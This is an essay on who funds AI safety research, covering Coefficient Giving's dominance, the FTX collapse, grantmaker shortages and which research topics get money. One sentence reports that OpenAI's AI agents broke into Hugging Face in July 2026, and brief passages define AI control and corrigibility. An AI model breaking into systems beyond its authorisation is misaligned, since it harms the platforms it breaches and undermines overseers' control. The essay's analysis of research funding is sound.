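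Public machines also suit some kinds of research better than others. Isambard-AI, Britain's national AI supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which provide about 48 million chip-hours a year. At the speed assumed above, it would need about a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, and nobody else could use it in the meantime. If each experiment needed 1,000 chip-hours, the same machine could run almost 48,000 of them in a year. That is enough to examine many ideas about existing models, provided universities can also pay the engineers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* points out that large clusters take considerable expertise to run.

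## Who pays for AI safety research

Neither customers nor investors have much reason to pay for research on harms that would fall on everyone. Philanthropists have paid for most of the independent work on such harms from AI, and for the past decade most of that philanthropic money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, an organisation they helped set up. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to attract other donors. At the time, Moskovitz had about $11 billion and Good Ventures held roughly another $10 billion, according to Forbes India.

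### The first funders

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other donors took the subject seriously. That year, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and Moskovitz and Tuna gave it about $1 million. In 2017, Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

One of the best early grants was much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that some students connected with Stanford ran as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first group and now trains around 100 people at a time. It reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, but the grant still looks very cheap.

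Other funders were smaller than Open Philanthropy, and some relied on the same fortune. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals, and got about 40% of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy. The fund's managers made their own decisions, so applicants still got a second opinion.

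### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched a funder called the Future Fund. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to several causes. AI safety projects received roughly $32 million of its grants between February and August. Open Philanthropy spent more than $70 million on AI safety in all of 2022.

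FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised. Others had received their grants but were afraid to spend them, because American law lets the administrators of a bankrupt company recover, or "claw back", some of the payments it made before it failed. Clawbacks are easiest for payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing.

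Suppose the fund had promised a small research group $1 million and paid $400,000 of it in September, and the group had hired four people expecting the full amount. After the bankruptcy, the group would never get the other $600,000 and might have to return the $400,000, so a careful director would have had to plan as if the whole grant were gone.

Some grantees gave money back. Effective Ventures housed several charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. In December 2023 it agreed to return $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety organisation, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's administrators also investigated $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety.

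Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for replacement money, but it could not cover every loss. Falling technology shares had shrunk its own assets in the same year that the field's second large donor lost money, and Open Philanthropy raised its standard for new grants. Its spending on AI safety fell to about $46 million in 2023, although its annual totals vary because some grants cover several years.

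FTX's Future Fund had also increased the number of people looking for money. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), a forum post about the shortage that followed, recalled that the fund's low standards had encouraged many people to start projects. Some of these were probably weak. Others, the commenter thought, were good projects that earlier funders had refused because the founders lacked connections or wrote poor proposals. If so, the Future Fund briefly funded some good ideas that others had missed, then left them without support.

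### Government money

Governments became significant funders in 2023. That April, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which is now the AI Security Institute. The United States founded its own institute later that year. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million in AI safety grants over two years, but $5 million of this came from Open Philanthropy.

The British institute runs the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million for outside researchers. Its backers include foundations as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government institutes can test models and advise ministers, but they have had trouble keeping staff, according to Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, interviewed in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

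### Who gives how much

The fullest public list of philanthropic funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), dated 1 November. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, includes itself in the list. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
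| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

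Coefficient's share falls from 72% of the total in 2025 to 54% in 2026, although its giving more than doubles. By the measure used for research topics in the previous section, funding is as concentrated in 2025 as if it came from about two funders of equal size, and in 2026 as if it came from three.

The forecasts for the other funders are less certain than the one for Coefficient. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes protection against biological threats. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If the foundation gave $130 million and Longview $100 million, Coefficient's share would be 61%.

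Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety, security and building up the field, and counts biosecurity separately. Manifund instead describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. By Coefficient's measure, it committed $351 million in 2025. This is less than Manifund's figure and would reduce Coefficient's share that year to 69%.

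The totals in the table are also commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Research in 2026 will therefore grow more slowly than these totals.

Manifund's table counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund this year and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that advises several donors. Adding these amounts to Coefficient's raises the share that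 comes mainly from his and Tuna's fortune to about 56%.

The table leaves out governments, AI companies' own safety teams and gifts of computing power, such as the $250 million worth that Nvidia has promised British researchers over five years. If these sources spent another $500 million in 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to about 43%. But that figure would make non-profits seem to have more alternatives to Coefficient than they do, because they can't apply for the money a company spends on its own safety team's salaries.

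An unknown applicant has even fewer options, because only six of the 13 funders accept general applications. Together, those six expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. Coefficient does have open calls, including one for people who want to found new AI safety organisations.

### What critics and defenders make of Coefficient's size

In 2025 the other listed funders gave a combined $157 million. If Coefficient had cut its giving by 40%, the others would have had to double theirs to make up the difference. A research group that loses Coefficient's support may therefore have to shrink or close, even if several smaller funders admire its work.

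People who receive the money have worried about this too. In 2023 a commenter from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, praised Open Philanthropy for handling its power carefully, for example by making a final grant to organisations it stopped funding, but still thought it unhealthy that most of the field's money came from one source. FAR.AI now makes grants itself, but with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

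A dominant funder's mistakes also have larger effects. Commenters still bring up the 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, which became one of the leading companies racing to build more powerful systems. OpenAI had other wealthy backers and might well have done so without the grant, and it was not foolish at the time to hope to influence a young laboratory. But the grant shows that even a funder that cares a great deal about safety can help a company whose later work it worries about.

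Critics also point to Coefficient's ties to Anthropic. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* (Spear's) reports that Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021 and that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Berger rejects the idea that his organisation is an "Anthropic Foundation". Effective altruism, which influenced both organisations, also has political opponents. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the White House has attacked the movement.

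Berger's defence is that nobody else would have paid. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger told Smith that Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He argued that governments move too slowly to build this expertise and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

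He is mostly right about the history. Open Philanthropy became dominant because it started early and other rich donors stayed away, and there is little sign that it drove anyone out. The sensible remedy is therefore to find more large donors, because if Coefficient gave less, good projects would have less money and no better alternatives.

### Money from AI companies

Most of the new donors probably made their money from AI. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund.

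The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson values this stake at about $130 billion, but it would be worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation that Spear's reports for April 2026. Forecasts of AI philanthropy are therefore rough, since estimates of even one foundation's wealth differ this much.

In the best-known forecast, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that listings by the two companies would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. American private foundations usually have to distribute only about 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate donors would give $18.5 billion.

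Most of this money will probably go to other causes, such as global health. But even 5% of $37 billion would give AI safety $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund expects from all the listed funders in 2026. Anthropic says it will continue to do much of its safety research inside the company and wants the public benefit fund to support other kinds of giving, so the founders and employees may matter more to independent researchers than the fund.

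The money may also be slow to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A philanthropy adviser told Spear's that he had not yet seen hard evidence of billions being committed.

As Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, independent research would then depend on the share prices of the companies it examines. If both companies lost half their value, Ransohoff's $370 billion would shrink to $185 billion, and giving at 10% a year would fall from $37 billion to $18.5 billion. Many donors would lose money at the same time, as they did in 2022, so having dozens of them would give less protection than one might expect. Moskovitz's older fortune might offer some protection, though a crash in AI shares would probably hurt other technology companies too.

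How much this would matter depends on why the shares fell. If AI had stopped improving, some safety research would become less urgent. But the shares could also halve because competition had pushed down prices while AI systems kept getting more powerful. Research groups would then have to lay off staff just when they had the most work to do. They can reduce this risk by asking for multi-year grants paid in cash.

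### Keeping funders independent

Donors who own AI shares can also have a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor holds $10 billion of Anthropic stock and gives $100 million to groups that want stricter AI laws. If the groups succeed and the share price falls by 2%, the donor loses another $200 million. The donor may not care, especially after promising to give most of the money away. But a researcher who wants to criticise the company might still hesitate to ask the donor for a grant.

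In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, which Forbes India valued at about $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. They can no longer profit from it personally, which addresses the simplest version of the objection. But any gains will go to their philanthropy, so they will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

When Coefficient makes new investments in AI and biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy work might affect. According to the foundation, Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Donating the shares is a much stronger safeguard than promising to ignore their price, but the separation is not quite complete, because Coefficient also funds malaria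 prevention and could give the foundation less cash if the shares rose.

Astralis, which works mainly in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, and none dominates. This makes it useful to anyone who wants to study AI companies without depending on them, but it has to turn down what may soon be the largest source of new donations. Manifund's description of the rule does not mention people who have only invested in AI companies.

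OpenAI has given money to Britain's Alignment Project and says the gift does not influence which projects are selected. The AI Security Institute runs the competition, which can protect individual researchers from the funder's influence. A company that dislikes the results could still give the programme nothing the next time, but this threat is less serious because the Alignment Project has many other backers.

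### Is money still scarce?

Before the FTX collapse, funders mostly complained that they could not find enough good people and projects. By July 2023 they could no longer afford every project they liked, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, which relied mainly on conversations with funders. Yet Open Philanthropy staff told one commenter that they had too few qualified grantmakers, the people who find and assess projects, to give the money away fast enough. Another commenter replied that a funder with money to spare would not have raised its standard for grants.

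Both shortages could exist at once because large and small projects relied on different funders. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. Suppose a grantmaker needs two weeks to assess a proposal of any size, and so handles about 25 a year. That person would give away more than $32 million a year in grants of the larger size, but less than $1 million in grants of the smaller size. A funder with plenty of money and few staff will therefore prefer large grants, and individuals can go unfunded even while money remains unspent.

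In 2025 Open Philanthropy's technical team still described grantmaking capacity as a limit, but Favaloro, who worked on the team, added that they had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient instead named funding and talent as the main limits on technical safety research. Within about a year, the same organisation had blamed shortages of grantmakers, projects, researchers and money. These explanations are compatible, since its teams work on different subjects, but they make it hard to know what an extra dollar would achieve.

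In 2026, Coefficient's grantmakers emphasized the shortage of grantmakers most. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work full-time. While at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough get refused or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that when Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually went unspent for another year.

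Muehlhauser was trying to recruit grantmakers, and many readers were unconvinced. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to choose grants. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop hiring this way if it doesn't.

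Muehlhauser replied that some of these organisations might be waiting for a review, or might want money from other funders to avoid relying on Coefficient. Additional spending could also be useful but fall short of Coefficient's standard. He added that the new staff would spend much of their time planning organisations that did not yet exist and finding people to run them, which takes far longer than judging an application.

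That is a good reason to hire more grantmakers if the new organisations succeed, but another commenter, Aaron Scher, said he had seen little evidence that they do. MATS, the usual example of success, doesn't settle the question because its founders started it themselves and then received a grant. Coefficient's largest grant to a new organisation, $160 million to the research group Resolution, is too recent to judge.

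More than 1,500 people applied for the jobs at Coefficient in that hiring round, according to a rejection email that one of them posted. Many were presumably unsuitable, and Muehlhauser said that experienced managers' time was also scarce. Even so, the shortage depends partly on how high Coefficient sets its hiring standard and how thoroughly it investigates each grant.

Coefficient's later results suggest that its procedures mattered a good deal. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025, but it still calls staff time the main limit on its growth. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, likewise warns that much of the new money may take years to distribute, though Coefficient is the charity's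 main funder.

Small projects can still run out of money. In July 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai finished giving away $1 million from a single donor. It received 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33 projects, at about $30,000 each. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it, though some may have found money elsewhere. Funding all 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

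## Which AI safety ideas get money and which do not

To find a safety idea that died for lack of money, we can look for a subject that researchers dropped and ask whether money was the reason. Agent foundations is the obvious candidate.

### Did agent foundations die?

Researchers in agent foundations ask, for example, how an ideal agent should reason about its own future decisions. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that turned to mathematical research in 2013. One of its best-known results, from 2016, describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

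Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by subject. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The percentages suggest a collapse, but the approximate numbers of papers behind them do not:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers at the ten conferences | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
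| Interpretability and related work | 19 | 417 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |

Silva found 37 papers on agent foundations over the six years, or about six a year. The topic's share of safety research fell because the rest of the field grew so fast. Interpretability's share also fell, from 55.9% to 32.5%, even though the number of interpretability papers grew more than twentyfold.

Still, agent foundations did not grow as fast as AI research in general. If it had, it would have produced about 17 papers in 2025 instead of eight. With numbers this small, chance could explain some of the difference. Silva also left out journals, workshops and papers that authors only post online, and a good deal of agent foundations research appears on forums such as LessWrong.

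The number of conference papers on a topic is a poor guide to its funding. Silva found only two papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. But Redwood Research, the best-known group in that area, had received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy by the end of 2023.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI, the main employer of agent foundations researchers, although the funder's advisers had strong reservations about the research. Its later grants were larger, including $7.7 million over two years in 2020, and two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI about $20 million in 2021. MIRI was therefore unusually well funded a few years before it stopped working on agent foundations.

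MIRI chose to give up agent foundations research. In late 2020 its leaders announced that a separate research programme, which they had started in 2017 and had been most hopeful about, had largely failed. They kept a small agent foundations team until 2024, when MIRI turned to policy and public communication. By then they thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments needed to stop companies from building more powerful systems. Some of the team carried on independently. Silva's figures show no drop in papers afterwards, and slightly more in 2025 than in 2020.

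Growth in other areas therefore explains nearly all of the fall in agent foundations' share. Researchers' own judgment probably explains why agent foundations didn't grow too, since from about 2020 they could test safety ideas on language models instead of reasoning about imaginary agents. Money may have reinforced this. A graduate who wanted a safety job in 2023 would have found far more openings in interpretability or evaluations, and might have chosen agent foundations if the jobs had been there. We can't tell from the papers how many people chose another area for this reason.

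### A large grant for theory

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 is strong evidence that safety funders will fund theory. Resolution is a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Coefficient promised $108 million outright and another $52 million if Resolution hires well and needs the compute, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

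Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. One of their approaches is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. A theorem might show that training by debate makes unsafe behaviour rare, given enough time and data. Its assumptions wouldn't hold exactly for a real neural network, so other researchers would run experiments to see how much of the guarantee still holds. The founders expect AI systems to do much of the mathematics and programming.

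Research on debate has continued despite losing one large backer. Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed the idea in 2018. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a team working on debate and related problems, then disbanded the team in May 2024. Some of the researchers who continued the work elsewhere now have more money than they could have expected when the team closed.

The grant's effect on agent foundations is less clear. Resolution listed the subject among its many interests in its launch announcement, but the areas it covers will depend on the research directors it hires. The founders think some ideas from agent foundations could improve the training of existing language models. A researcher who wants to study ideal agents for their own sake may still have to find support elsewhere.

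The grant also went to people with outstanding records. Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and his co-founder Daniel Murfet gave up a permanent university post in mathematics to work on alignment. Coefficient Giving moved even faster for Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Twelve days after first speaking to him, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. These decisions, like those of the venture investors who backed Yann LeCun, are weak evidence of an unknown researcher's chances.

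Resolution's founders acknowledge that they could make things harder for newcomers. Experienced researchers who can start an organisation are scarce, and Resolution wants to hire them. It doesn't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring, but it has a small budget for grants to outside researchers, which could help a little.

### A small fund for corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it helps people correct it, for example by pointing out its own flaws and letting them shut it down. Max Harms, who runs the Corrigibility Research Fund (2026), started it because he thought nearly all safety funding went to evaluations, control or interpretability. More than 100 people applied to its first round, asking for about $2.5 million in total. The fund gave eight of them a total of $132,000, in grants of $1,500 to $35,000. Resolution's grant was about 1,200 times that total.

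Money limited what Harms could fund. In Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, he reports that on first reading he thought about 25% of the applications were promising or very promising. He published a list of nine that he liked but did not fund. At the average request of $30,000, funding all nine would have cost $270,000, less than 0.2% of Resolution's grant. Harms encouraged many of the unsuccessful applicants to try Lightcone Commons, which had far more to give, so a refusal from his fund isn't enough to show that a good idea went unfunded.

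Harms also measured how much his decisions depended on having only one judge. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess 93 of the applications using his written criteria. Its assessments led him to drop some he had liked (about 9% of the 93) and to reconsider roughly four (4%) he had dismissed. Because Claude used his criteria and could sometimes see his replies to applicants, someone with different views might have found more to reconsider.

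At least three of the eight grants went to proposals that applicants had revised in response to Harms's comments. Jared Glover, a roboticist, first suggested work that looked to Harms like ordinary interpretability and control research, then refined it to deal more directly with corrigibility. This steering was mild and probably useful, since the fund exists to support research on one subject, but it shows that researchers will rethink a project for as little as $12,500.

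Harms also wanted to support philosophical work on corrigibility, a mathematical definition of it, and research on how it might affect the welfare of AI systems, but almost nobody proposed any of these. Perhaps people expected funders to prefer experiments, or perhaps few know how to do such work. In either case, more money for the same applicants would not have produced these proposals.

### Grants and papers by subject

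In a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, covering 18 lines of research from 2005 to June 2026, agent foundations had more recorded grant money per paper than average. So did governance and research on supervising systems more capable than people. If donors had severely underfunded agent foundations, we would expect it to have little grant money per paper. The dataset counts papers by matching keywords related to each subject, which probably misses many relevant papers that never use the phrase "agent foundations", so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

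Interpretability is at the other extreme, with about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as safety research as a whole. The dataset records only $1 million in grants for interpretability, out of $764 million for all subjects.

That figure is misleading because most of the money for interpretability doesn't come from grants. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers, and the dataset leaves out that spending. It also keeps venture investment separate from grants. Including Goodfire's $50 million round alone would lower interpretability's score from 37 to about 0.8, slightly below average. Interpretability would then look slightly overfunded instead of being the most neglected subject in the dataset, even without counting company salaries.

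The dataset also misses many grants. It lists 79 in all, whereas Manifund counts 232 from Coefficient in 2025 alone. The dataset is more useful for seeing when a new kind of funder arrived than for comparing how much each subject received.

Evaluations are the clearest example of a new funder's effect. The dataset records no grants for them before 2024 and about $97 million since, mostly from governments. Canada promised $36.5 million, Australia $19.7 million, and the United States and the European Union about $10 million each. The dataset must be missing earlier funding, since independent groups were already being paid to test models before 2024. Some of the later figures are budgets for whole institutes, and Canada's covers five years. Even so, governments greatly expanded the field within about two years. Officials could use test results immediately, but they have no immediate use for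 theoretical work such as a theorem about ideal agents.

A subject can also disappear from lists of safety research because it succeeded. The dataset's last event for reward modelling, in which a system learns what people want from their judgments, is from 2017. Companies then adopted the method to train chatbots, and papers on it and closely related techniques rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Safety funders had little reason to keep paying for this work because every large AI company needed it.

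### Money withdrawn for other reasons

Funders sometimes drop a subject without deciding that the research is bad. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several areas that had received less than 5% of the money Open Philanthropy directed. These areas included the moral status of AI systems, the welfare of wild animals and insects, and parts of the rationalist community, a movement around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. Moskovitz said in public comments that each additional area took up his attention and exposed him to more criticism, and that these limited him more than money did.

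Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley, was one organisation that lost support. Many agent foundations researchers publish on LessWrong, so Lightcone's closure could have harmed work that Good Ventures had never judged. In late 2024 Lightcone asked the public for about $3 million to cover the next year. It survived, and in 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons and took in the Corrigibility Research Fund.

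Moskovitz has since funded some of the same circles through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. He planned to give Lightcone Commons $10 million over its first year if all went well. Other people recommend which projects receive this money, so he doesn't have to investigate or defend each subject himself. Lightcone Commons normally charges a 3% fee for running the process.

Research on the moral status of AI also found other backers. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, includes AI welfare among its subjects. The exits of 2024 therefore disrupted research without obviously ending any line of it. The timing was lucky for the safety groups, because other donors were about to increase their giving. The same exits would probably have done more damage after the FTX collapse in 2022.

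A funder may also withdraw support because it objects to the researcher. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, an independent researcher known for work related to agent foundations. According to Manifund, the fund said it had learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. It had already paid him a smaller grant. Funders are entitled to choose whom they support, but a decision like this is not evidence about the research, and it can badly harm a field with few researchers.

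The same fund had trouble with politically sensitive proposals. In 2026 its evaluators recommended some grants that the organisation running the process then declined to arrange. It also asked outside groups for advice on 30 to 35 proposals whose possible harms were in dispute. Such checks are reasonable for work that might hurt people, but they can discourage unpopular research, especially if applicants don't know in advance what counts as too controversial.

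Universities and charities can also withdraw support, so organisations don't close only because donors lose interest. The Future of Humanity Institute, where much early thinking about AI risk took place, closed in April 2024 after Oxford's philosophy faculty had for several years stopped it from hiring and raising money. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, partly because its parent organisation found it awkward to make grants to individuals, companies and policy work.

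### Complaints about funders' tastes

Some critics think the people who fund AI safety agree with each other too much. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Silva summarises, describe AI safety as a community with shared methods, a common concern about catastrophe and overlapping funders. Funders in such a community would tend to judge proposals similarly.

Some of the people who shape grant decisions work with more than one funder. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund (which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund), and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, are both among the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of another funder's safety programme. An applicant whom one of these funders turns down may meet the same person at the next. The overlap exists partly because there are few experienced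 grantmakers, and it doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes.

Researchers also tend to work within separate groups. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who wrote papers together in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with discrimination, privacy and other present harms. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. But 51% of the authors they compared had used terms from both fields, so the division is less strict than it looks from collaborations alone. People may also choose colleagues with similar interests, whatever funders do.

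Silva argues that this division determines whose suffering counts as a safety problem. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These counts depend partly on the study's rules, which usually put research on social bias in the ethics category. To check this, Silva also examined 254 papers about race from any category and found that only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

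Research on racial harm exists, so the idea has not died, but Silva's finding could matter a great deal for who funds it. If most new money goes to projects that count as AI safety, a researcher who studies how a chatbot treats Black patients may not qualify, even if the work is excellent. Safety funders could reply that they concentrate on catastrophic risks because other donors neglect those risks. That is a fair reason to divide the work, provided that somebody else is funding research on racial harm.

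Critics also say that the field prefers cheap technical work to studies of people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The researchers agreed that studies of people were valuable but said they lacked time, money and access to participants. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value such studies less. In Silva's data, about 1% of safety papers studied people, while 94% used automated measurements.

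Studying users can cost far more than testing a model. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, a researcher might follow 1,000 users for three months. At $100 each, that would cost $100,000 before salaries. Giving a model 1,000 written questions might cost $10 and take an afternoon, but it could be the wrong test because it measures what the model writes, not what happens to the user. Bo and colleagues' respondents were mostly academics in North America and Europe, and people who care about user studies were probably more willing to be interviewed. Their complaint about cost is still plausible, and a funder could address it by paying for some of these studies.

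Writers on safety forums also complain that funders rely too much on reputation. Harms admits to doing this. He often learned more from an applicant's record than from the application, but worried that relying on records favoured people who were already known. He also marked applicants down for proposals that an AI system had obviously written, though he knew this could hurt capable outsiders who did not know how to write a convincing one. According to *Grant Program*, FAR.AI went further and considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacked the staff to assess others.

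Such filters save time and keep out fraud. Harms received more than 100 applications for a fund that could make only a few grants, and some came from obvious scammers. But somebody with a new idea and no contacts may have only the idea to show.

### What funders say in reply

Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", so that its staff can concentrate on the most important. This is a sensible use of limited time if the staff can tell which proposals those are. Proposals from outsiders take the longest to check, so they may lose out even when the grantmakers have nothing against them.

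Funders have also asked for more unusual work, which weakens the claim that safety funders want only conventional experiments. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas, one of which was new "moonshots" for making AI systems safe when they are much more capable than people. ILIAD, a smaller organisation, funds basic alignment research and accepts applications from people outside universities.

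The largest current funding call is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), which is for people who want to found organisations to work on problems "that no one owns". Funding starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. This may help people whose ideas don't fit any existing organisation. But Coefficient also publishes a list of projects it would like to see, and founders have a reason to choose from it. The smallest grants are nearly six times the largest one from the Corrigibility Research Fund, so the programme better suits people ready to run an organisation than people who need six months to develop a theory.

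We will learn more when Coefficient announces which projects it chose. If most of the founders have worked at leading AI companies and plan to do familiar research, Tailwind will have increased the amount of safety work without adding much variety. An early grant to an unknown founder with an idea that other funders had rejected would be better evidence of openness than the wording of the call.

### Records that would settle the question

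No safety idea on record clearly meets the definition of a missed good idea. Funders have refused proposals they liked. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard because it was unsure how much money it would have, according to EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023). But nobody has published what became of those projects or whether other funders refused them too.

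To find out which AI safety ideas go unfunded, funders would need to keep a shared record of every proposal they refuse, with a short description of the idea, the amount requested, the reviewers' scores and the reason for the refusal. The reasons matter because they have different remedies. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from a general grants programme that funded 42 of 654 applications, gives several. Sometimes the organisers ran out of money, had conflicts of interest or couldn't assess an idea deeply enough to support it. More money would help in the first case, an independent funder in the second and a better-informed reviewer in the third.

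The record would also have to link proposals for the same project. Suppose five funders report a total of 1,000 refusals. These could be 1,000 projects that were each refused once and perhaps funded elsewhere, or 200 projects that all five funders refused. We know that the projects had run out of funders only in the second case. Funders can't tell which case they are looking at unless they compare their lists. Applicants would have to agree to that comparison, and some would reasonably want their ideas kept private.

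After about five years, somebody would need to check whether the applicants had done the work anyway, whether others had, and whether it was useful. Experts who didn't know which projects had received grants could judge the results. They should concentrate on proposals close to the funding cutoff.

Several funders already have lists of proposals that reviewers liked but that were refused. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 41 shortlisted proposals it refused, the 58 endorsed projects that grantmaking.ai could not afford and the nine on Harms's list make 108 in total, which could be compared with 101 that received grants. That would be enough to find individual cases of good ideas that stalled.

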